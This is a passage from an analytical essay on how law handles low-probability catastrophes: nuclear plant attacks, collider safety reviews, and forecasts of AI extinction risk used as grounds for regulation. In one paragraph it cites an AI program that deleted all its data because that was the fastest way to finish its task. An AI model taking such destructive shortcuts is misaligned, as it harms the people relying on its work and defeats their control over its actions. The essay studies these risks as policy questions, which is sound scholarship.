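One ground was causation. The judges required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between renewing the licence and the effects of an attack, a test from two Supreme Court decisions. The Court had held in 1983 that the NRC need not study the psychological harm to neighbours who feared the restart of the Three Mile Island plant, and in 2004 that a trucking agency need not study pollution from Mexican trucks it had no power to exclude. The Third Circuit limited the effects an agency must study to those within its control. The NRC does not control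 airspace, and an attack would require both a criminal act and a failure by the authorities responsible for preventing it. The judges also drew on tort law, including the court's earlier ruling that fertiliser manufacturers were not liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

The comparison with the trucks is strained because the trucking agency had to certify every truck that met its rules, whereas the NRC can refuse to renew a reactor's licence. Although the NRC cannot stop a hijacker, it decides whether the reactor he might hit is still running.

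The other ground is more convincing. In a study covering all plants, the NRC had said that it could not quantify the threat of sabotage but believed the risk was small. It had also said that a radioactive release caused by sabotage would be no worse than one from a severe accident starting inside the plant, which it had already analysed. New Jersey gave no evidence that an aircraft attack would be different. The judges agreed with the state that merely calling a risk unquantifiable does not excuse an agency from studying it, but they required the challenger to show that a more meaningful analysis was possible.

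Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes the Oyster Creek and Diablo Canyon decisions as a circuit split. The courts did split on causation, and New Jersey would have lost on that ground however good its evidence. They were much closer on probability, since neither required a numerical estimate or treated the lack of one as decisive. The NRC had given some account of the consequences of an attack on Oyster Creek but had refused to do so for the Diablo Canyon casks.

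### The 2025 changes to environmental review

In February 2025, following an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective that April. These included the 1986 language about catastrophic effects of low probability. Agencies now follow their own procedures and the act itself, which since 2023 has required them to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. No government-wide regulation now specifies that these can include very unlikely catastrophes.

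In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed judges' review of environmental impact statements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the railway's impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, because it covered too little of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The justices reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer to its choices about scope and detail if those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

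The decision does not directly overrule the Ninth Circuit, because an attack on a plant isn't a separate project. But the justices relied on the same two causation precedents as the Third Circuit, and an agency that leaves an attack out of its review now has a better chance of winning in court. An agency that chooses to study one gets the same deference.

### Significant risk and zero release

An impact statement only informs a decision, and an agency ordering companies to reduce a risk may have to prove more. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA presumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit.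 Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing level.

He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist, though the risk could be as low as one in a thousand. The agency could also make cautious assumptions when the data were unclear.

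The chlorinated water risk is less clearly negligible than it seems, because at one in a billion per glass, it would kill about one person a day if 225 million people each drank four glasses daily. A one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that kills six billion people also looks negligible to each of them, but the expected harm is six deaths. Stevens's numbers are a poor guide to such a disaster because he was interpreting a statute about individual workers and had no reason to consider an accident that would kill everyone at once.

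Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that the plurality would leave workers unprotected where science could not yet measure the danger. Better estimates for benzene later became available, and in 1987 OSHA imposed the same limit of 1 part per million after calculating that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. OSHA could calculate this because researchers had counted leukaemia deaths among workers, which is not possible for a disaster without precedent.

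An agency may also decide that an uncertain danger is too small to count. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), environmental groups challenged the NRC's instruction that reactor licensing boards should assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. No permanent repository existed, and the NRC admitted it was unsure whether one would work perfectly. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the instruction because the NRC had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose and balanced it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. Justice O'Connor added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

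This fits Phillips-Robins's remark about agencies rounding small risks of disaster down to zero, but the NRC had to explain why it treated this risk as zero. It had examined the risk, which it later refused to do at Diablo Canyon.

### How physicists bounded the risk from colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State smashed gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it started in 2000, some people feared it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

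Brookhaven's director commissioned a report from the physicists Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999). They argued from theory that strangelets were unlikely to be stable, that any stable ones would probably be positively charged and so repel nuclei, and that colliders were poorly suited to making them. They also pointed out that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a related argument in *Will Relativistic Heavy-Ion Colliders Destroy Our Planet?* (1999). If collisions between cosmic rays in space produced dangerous strangelets, these would drift into stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see far more explosions than they do. From this they calculated that the chance of disaster over about ten years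 of running the collider was below 1 in 50 million.

That figure is the highest probability that this one piece of evidence leaves open, not an estimate of how likely the disaster is. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. The most conservative limit in the Brookhaven report allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent accepted that the Brookhaven report also contained theoretical arguments, but he objected that several physicists had presented the limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves, without asking how small a risk to everyone on Earth would have to be before it was acceptable.

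Richard Posner did a similar calculation in dollars in *Catastrophe* (2004). He assumed a 1 in 10 million annual chance that RHIC would destroy the world, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, so the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to make the collider a bad investment given his equally rough guesses about its scientific benefits. But the limit from CERN works out at about 1 in 500 million a year, which would reduce the expected cost to $1.2 million. His proposal for a federal board to review dangerous research is easier to defend than his conclusion about the collider, because it doesn't depend on the probability he assumed.

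Relying on survival as evidence is also a problem, because people would always find themselves on a planet that had survived, however common such disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural events of this kind destroy a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years.

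CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, revived the argument, this time mainly over microscopic black holes. The laboratory's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to at least 100,000 LHC programmes. Critics pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, old white dwarfs and neutron stars should not exist, but astronomers observe many of them.

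### When the safety argument may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very small risks this assumption can matter more than the result. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million to the overall probability of disaster, a hundred times the number in the report.

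Scientists do make such mistakes. Ord and his colleagues cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which the designers overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's lithium isotopes. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The equation undermines confidence in a figure such as one in a billion when only one argument supports it. It doesn't show that the LHC is dangerous, because nobody knows the value of P(X | not A), and a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Several arguments that don't share assumptions give much stronger support. The LHC physicists could say that the collider would probably make no black holes, that any it did make should evaporate at once, and that the survival of dense stars shows they would be harmless even if they didn't evaporate. All three arguments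 would have to be wrong before anyone was at risk. Both colliders have since run for years without disaster, which rules out a high probability of one but cannot distinguish 1 in 50 million from zero.

### Why the collider lawsuit failed

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Wagner had earlier sued unsuccessfully over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The defendants in the Hawaii case included the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN, and the plaintiffs argued that the federal agencies owed the public an environmental impact statement. According to Conflict of Laws, one of the plaintiffs told the New York Times that his strategy focused on the American parties and that he had added CERN to save money.

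In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether CERN's collider was safe. The National Environmental Policy Act covers only "major Federal actions", and the judge applied that term by looking at the government's share of the funding and its control over the project. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and earlier courts had found shares of up to 10 percent too small. It also had no vote on CERN's council. This test does not consider how much harm a project might cause.

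The plaintiffs had also invoked the European precautionary principle, which the judge rejected because it was not part of American law. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the collider but wrote that Congress had not passed NEPA to let them debate it in federal court. By then the LHC had started up, run for nine days and broken down, as Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) recounts.

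Wagner appealed, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit ruled against him for a different reason. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the short decision. The judges held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in federal court needs an actual or threatened injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and the judges required a "credible threat of harm". He would have failed even with better evidence, because CERN owned and ran the collider and he had never properly served it with the lawsuit, so an order against the US government would have changed nothing.

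The ruling is correct on the last point, since a court in Hawaii could not have stopped a collider near Geneva by ordering an American agency to write a report. The requirement of a credible threat is harder to assess. People whose fears turn out to be justified can normally sue afterwards, but nobody would be left to sue if the Earth were destroyed. But if imagining a catastrophe were enough for standing, anyone could challenge any project in court.

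In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggests how judges could consider such claims without deciding the physics. They could ask whether the people who wrote the safety assessment had a stake in the project, whether the underlying theory was settled, and whether anyone independent had checked the work. Judges know how to assess such questions, which address the kind of error that Ord and his colleagues describe. They would still have to decide how much doubt justifies stopping an experiment.

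### Studying a risk and stopping it

These decisions leave agencies considerable freedom. An agency may study a catastrophe even if nobody can assign it a probability, and under the Ninth Circuit's decision it must do so if the risk is not insignificant and its own action might contribute to it. It can satisfy that duty by describing what might happen, and may then go ahead with the action. Whether it may impose precautions on others depends on the statute. OSHA has to find a significant risk, while other laws require less. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about greenhouse gases, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to act because of uncertainty about climate change unless it said the uncertainty was too great for a reasoned judgment.

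The justices let Massachusetts sue in that case partly because it was a state and was already losing coastline to rising seas. Private plaintiffs can sometimes sue over small risks too. In a 2006 case about an ozone-depleting pesticide, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 sufficient for the Natural Resources Defense Council to sue. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would be expected to develop skin cancer.

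That reasoning does not carry over to an all-or-nothing catastrophe. If a project has a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one member of the group dies is also 1 in 50 million, however many people join. The plaintiff also needs a defendant who controls the danger, and evidence that the danger is more than conjecture. Even then, the court may order only a better report. To stop the project in the meantime, she would need a preliminary injunction, which requires showing under *Winter* that irreparable harm is likely.

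## Estimates of extinction risk from AI as grounds for regulation

Physicists could set an upper limit on the risk from colliders because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years, but there is no such record for AI systems more capable than people. Those who want governments to guard against extinction by AI give different and sometimes inconsistent arguments. Some argue that any probability above zero is enough. Others cite surveys in which experts put it at several percent, or say that nobody knows the probability and that governments should therefore plan for the worst.

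### From a non-zero chance to a legal duty

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published 23 principles for AI. One of them calls for catastrophic AI risks to be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", which restates the expected-harm rule. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about this principle. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that even a small probability of extinction "becomes very impactful once multiplied by all the people it will affect". Bart Selman of Cornell was "quite certain it's not zero" and wanted researchers to take it seriously even if very advanced AI was far off.

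Selman added that only part of the research community needed to do so. A non-zero probability cannot by itself support much more than that modest conclusion. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University worried about harms that would affect everyone but have a probability of, say, 0.000001 percent, because such large numbers "break the formula every time". With eight billion people, his example comes to 80 expected deaths, which would not outweigh a government's other priorities. It would do so only if the harm also included the loss of everyone who might have lived later.

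In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) argues that superhuman AI could emerge within a few years and that people must act now to protect democracy, human rights and their own existence. The Journal of Democracy, which published the essay, summarises the danger by saying there is "currently no guarantee that we will be able to control" such systems. This reasoning resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, since ignorance counts against the technology. But no new technology comes with a guarantee, so the argument also needs evidence that losing control is a realistic possibility.

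Druzin and colleagues argue that experts' warnings about AI are enough to give states a legal duty to take precautions. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states' duty of due diligence applies even where the science is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This test suits their argument because it requires evidence of a risk but no numerical estimate of it. They also invoke the right to life in human rights treaties, which binds states and not companies, and argue that states must protect people from private developers too.

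They go furthest on the burden of proof, arguing that governments should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential effects, including any existential threat. They concede that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Taken literally, their standard would also stop nearly every release, since by their own account even the creators of these systems do not understand them.

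### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Druzin and colleagues also rely on the Anti-Catastrophe Principle from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, which allows precaution when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign it a probability. Regulators may then insist on a large margin of safety with less evidence than usual, but they should choose the least costly way to achieve their goals.

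Extinction clearly meets the condition about catastrophe, although many of the smaller harms in recent AI laws might not. The condition that probabilities be unknown is harder to meet, because supporters of regulation often want to cite a number as well. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) mentions a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent, then recommends maximin because he considers the risk uncertain. If officials can use the 10 percent estimate, they can multiply it by the harm and do not need a rule for unknown probabilities; otherwise, the estimate cannot be used to show that the risk is large.

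Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, could take a middle position. Experts' warnings might show that the threat is realistic but leave its probability anywhere from well below 1 percent to above 10 percent. This would be closer to what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty than to complete ignorance. Officials could then identify precautions that are worth their cost even at the low end of the range, and would need the anti-catastrophe principle only for the more expensive ones.

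Maximin also doesn't support the regulation that Tokson wants. He thinks it justifies any regulation that "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", and his example of a good first step is SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. The worst outcome would still have been possible under those requirements, as it is under most AI precautions, so Tokson's case for them works only as an argument about expected harm.

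The condition about cost only helps officials choose between measures that give the same protection. A safety test and a ban give different protection, so to choose between them, officials have to decide how much safety is worth the cost.

### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to obtain usable probabilities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, tried to change one another's minds. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose using such forecasts for policy but consider the tournament the best exercise of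 its kind.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. Few people changed their minds, even though participants were paid for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of that disagreement came from broader differences in worldview.

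The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, later surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and a mean above 10 percent. Tokson's statement that a majority put the risk at 10 percent or more is consistent only with the higher median. Critics of the survey also point out that the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't.

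The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked them how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population. A forecaster should give this at least as high a probability as extinction, because it also includes disasters that most people survive. The answers therefore cannot simply replace the 2022 figures. The panel has also begun answering earlier questions again, which makes it possible to see whether forecasters respond to new evidence. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one such repeat, for a question about AI's effect on society.

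The experts' median of 3 percent is much higher than the probabilities discussed in earlier cases. The collider physicists argued about limits such as 1 in 50 million, and Justice Stevens's example of a significant risk was 1 in 1,000. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, 3 percent comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent to about 1 in 20,000. With eight billion people at risk, expected deaths by 2100 are 240 million on the experts' median and 30 million on the superforecasters'.

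Anyone who trusts either estimate can defend substantial precautions with an ordinary expected-value calculation, without Cheney's rule or maximin, provided that the precautions work. The bigger problem is the quality of the evidence behind the estimates.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that governments owe a justification to the people they restrict. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who bans the open release of AI models deprives companies and users of its benefits, so if she bases the ban on a probability, she has to explain where that probability came from. They then consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

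One way to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

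A good theory can make up for a shortage of cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, then estimate how much energy would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and nobody has a comparable model of these factors. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates can't be used to predict whether people would lose control of it.

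That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates rare events. They imagine two forecasters. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. A common way to score them is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If ε is G's lowest permitted forecast, F's average advantage over G is roughly ε², while chance makes the average score after N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage stands out only when N is around

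1/ε⁴,

which is 100 million forecasts when ε is 0.01. With another common measure, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

This result depends on the mix of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor spread the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. Suppose someone instead tests G on 300 independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. G gives each a 1 percent chance, and almost certainly none happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent, so her exaggeration would soon become apparent. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem than scoring, because a forecaster who did well on 300 bank failures and volcanic eruptions might still have no skill at predicting extinction by AI.

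Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages forecasters from answering zero, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside most reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This rule is defensible for legislators, but a list that omits most biases in the other direction cannot establish that the true figure is lower.

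They conclude that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which goes beyond what this argument supports. A reader replied below the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a restriction would raise it.

Another reader argued that even if the forecasts are good, officials judging a precaution need to know the probability of harm with it and without it. They can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes. AI has no clear baseline without precautions, because companies already work on making their systems reliable to satisfy customers. A forecast of 3 percent includes each forecaster's guess about future safety work, and it doesn't show how much any particular law would change the risk.

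### Tokson's reply

Tokson objects that the principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and people dispute many of those measures. He is right that legislators cannot wait for everyone to agree, but officials may still owe the public a better explanation for a ban than for a reporting requirement. This weaker version of the principle is enough to support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about restricting AI development.

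He also rejects the claim that human extinction from AI has no useful precedents. He divides the path to extinction into steps, each with its own precedents. Computers had already surpassed people in narrow areas such as chess and Go, which gives some indication of whether they might do so generally. AI systems had also pursued goals their makers didn't intend, including a program that was supposed to sort data but deleted everything because that was the fastest way to finish. For the last step, he points to species that became extinct after more capable ones arrived. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, extinctions have run at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

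One needs only to multiply the component probabilities, he writes. In symbols, the chance of extinction by this route is

P(capable AI) × P(misaligned | capable AI) × P(extinction | capable and misaligned AI),

where "misaligned" means that the AI acts against human goals, and the upright bar means "given". This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. They dismissed animal extinctions as evidence about building or losing control of superintelligence, but Tokson uses them only to estimate what might happen afterwards.

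Tokson doesn't give a number for any step. If each probability could be anywhere between 10 and 90 percent, the product could be anywhere between 0.1 and 73 percent, a wider range than the middle half of the experts' answers in 2022. He cites past programs that pursued the wrong goal, which shows that this can happen, but not how often engineers would fail to notice and correct it in a system powerful enough to threaten everyone. Splitting the problem into steps helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't by itself make the final probability reliable.

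### Whether officials can do without a probability

Tokson and his opponents agree that nobody can calculate the risk precisely. According to Phillips-Robins, the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that some probabilities lack "any credible epistemic warrant" even if people can be pressed to give them. In such cases they consider maximin and maximax (choosing the option with the best possible outcome) equally rational. Neither side would welcome this conclusion, because it means one official could stop AI to avoid extinction and another could speed it up in the hope of curing every disease, without either making a mistake.

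Phillips-Robins rejects this because he thinks, like the economist Milton Friedman, that people's decisions imply probabilities even when they refuse to name them. Someone who says nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, and then takes the subway, evidently thinks the chance is small.

He also cites the Dutch book argument, which shows how people who bet on inconsistent probabilities lose money. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an AI model is dangerous and a 60 percent chance that it is safe. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the model is dangerous, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is safe. She would then spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1, losing 20 cents in either case. She can avoid this loss only if her two probabilities add up to 100 percent. But 1 and 99 add up to 100 just as 50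 and 50 do, so she can't use the argument to work out how likely the model is to be dangerous.

The political theorist Jon Elster raised a similar doubt. He wrote that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Phillips-Robins answers that rules such as maximin are just as exposed to human bias, and that officials can improve their estimates as they learn more. This is a good answer where feedback arrives in time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of real work or effects on employment, because forecasters can find out whether they were right. Extinction provides no such feedback, and good milestone forecasts would help with only some of Tokson's steps.

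Phillips-Robins's argument about thresholds is stronger. Most supporters of precaution want to act only on plausible threats, so they have to decide how plausible a threat must be. He points out that the right cut-off may differ between a reactor accident and an escaped pathogen. Setting these cut-offs requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities. A court that applied the tribunal's "plausible indications" standard to AI would face the same difficulty.

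### Unlimited losses and Pascal's mugging

Even when a probability is available, the size of the harm can overwhelm the calculation, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed for climate change. When Phillips-Robins wrote, climate scientists gave a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 2 to 5 degrees Celsius, which implies roughly a 5 percent chance of more. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming above 6 degrees is very unlikely. If they have a "fat tail", where the chances of extreme outcomes fall off slowly, the chance of warming above 10 degrees could be more than 1 percent.

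According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss is infinite under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. In a simplified example, each possible disaster in an endless series is twice as bad as the one before but half as likely. Each adds the same amount to the expected harm, so the total has no limit. A government that followed the calculation would give up almost everything it had to reduce the risk.

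Phillips-Robins replies that losses cannot be infinite, because nothing worse than extinction can happen to humanity and people accept some risk of death for other benefits. A limit on losses ends the series, but the expected harm then depends on where it ends. In the simplified example, a series of 40 disasters gives four times the expected harm of a series of 10, although the extra disasters have a combined probability below 1 in 1,000. An AI policy based on such a calculation would depend mostly on the value someone chose for human survival.

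Critics often compare the case for AI regulation to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. In a finite version, called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. He can name a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile, however little you believe him.

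This reasoning is harder to reject than it looks. Phillips-Robins starts with a choice between certainly saving one life and having a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million. Nearly everyone would choose the second option. Another option that reduces the chance by the same small proportion but saves vastly more lives looks better still. After about 460,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 percent. Anyone who rejects that final option has to say which step was mistaken.

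An extinction probability of 3 percent, or even 0.38 percent, is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments. People routinely insure against events this unlikely, so the comparison with Pascal works only if the forecasts are too high by a very large factor. Narayanan and Kapoor think they may be. They also note that a 1 percent risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, even without counting future generations. At that level, the dispute is about the evidence for the 1 percent estimate and has little to do with Pascal's argument.

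### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that an extinction risk from AI of around 1 percent could justify spending roughly 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it, if the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years and depending on how well the spending works. The estimate assumes that people care only about their own lives. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

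In his model, people face a single chance of extinction at the end of a period, usually ten years. If they spend x on safety, the chance is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best spending level is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or more than $13,000 per American, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level falls to 5.9 percent of GDP. If people also value one future generation, it rises to 29.5 percent.

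Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran 10 million simulations with the starting risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations. As an approximation, people should spend nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1.

T is the number of years, ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and W is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all of the removable risk. In the main case, the product of the three is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the starting risk is 0.1 percent and nothing else changes, the product is 0.3, and even the first dollar of safety spending costs more than it is worth.

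By the same approximation, the break-even probability is about a third of 1 percent over the decade. The AI experts' median from 2022, spread evenly to 2100, comes to about 0.4 percent a decade, which is just enough to justify some spending. The superforecasters' median comes to about 0.05 percent, which is far too low to justify any. This comparison is rough, because the danger might be concentrated in a few decades and the forecasters were allowing for some safety work that δ₀ leaves out. Still, it shows that a government using the model would have to choose between the two groups' estimates.

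It is even less certain how effective the spending would be, because Jones has no data on how much it reduces the risk. Nate Soares, who was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related criticism of the 2017 principle. He told Conn that people should give a risk attention in proportion to how useful that attention would be, which might mean working on a smaller risk first. Jones acknowledges the limits of his estimate, and Gilson (2026) quotes him as unable to say exactly what the right number is. His model also assumes that AI will be developed. It can support a large budget for safety research, but it doesn't address whether governments should slow AI down.

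### The cost of delay

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. He supposes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. In slides summarising the results, Jones (2025) reports that people should accept a risk of up to 33 percent if their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, as many economists assume, the limit drops to 2 percent or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption and more from additional years of life.

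AI might also add years of life. If it halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even the more cautious people in Jones's model would accept about a 25 percent risk of extinction. This follows from treating death from AI and death from cancer as equivalent, so that only each person's total risk of death matters. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues would accept a much lower risk. Jones also compares having AI with never having it, whereas many proposals would only delay it.

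Postponing AI can still lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve that number immediately, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4 percent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent would have to believe that the extra year removed practically all of it, while a modest improvement in safety would be enough for someone who puts it at 12 percent. Both would need a reason to think that developers would use the year to make AI safer.

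Opponents of regulation usually emphasise its economic cost. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of agreement about existential risk, and would postpone regulation until officials know more. Waiting helps only if officials learn enough before the harm occurs. Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

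Economists disagree about whether the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to delay new technology. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if its damage would be permanent. He also cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period in which humanity cannot yet afford enough protection. Their argument depends on people spending the extra wealth on safety.

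### Policies worth having at any probability

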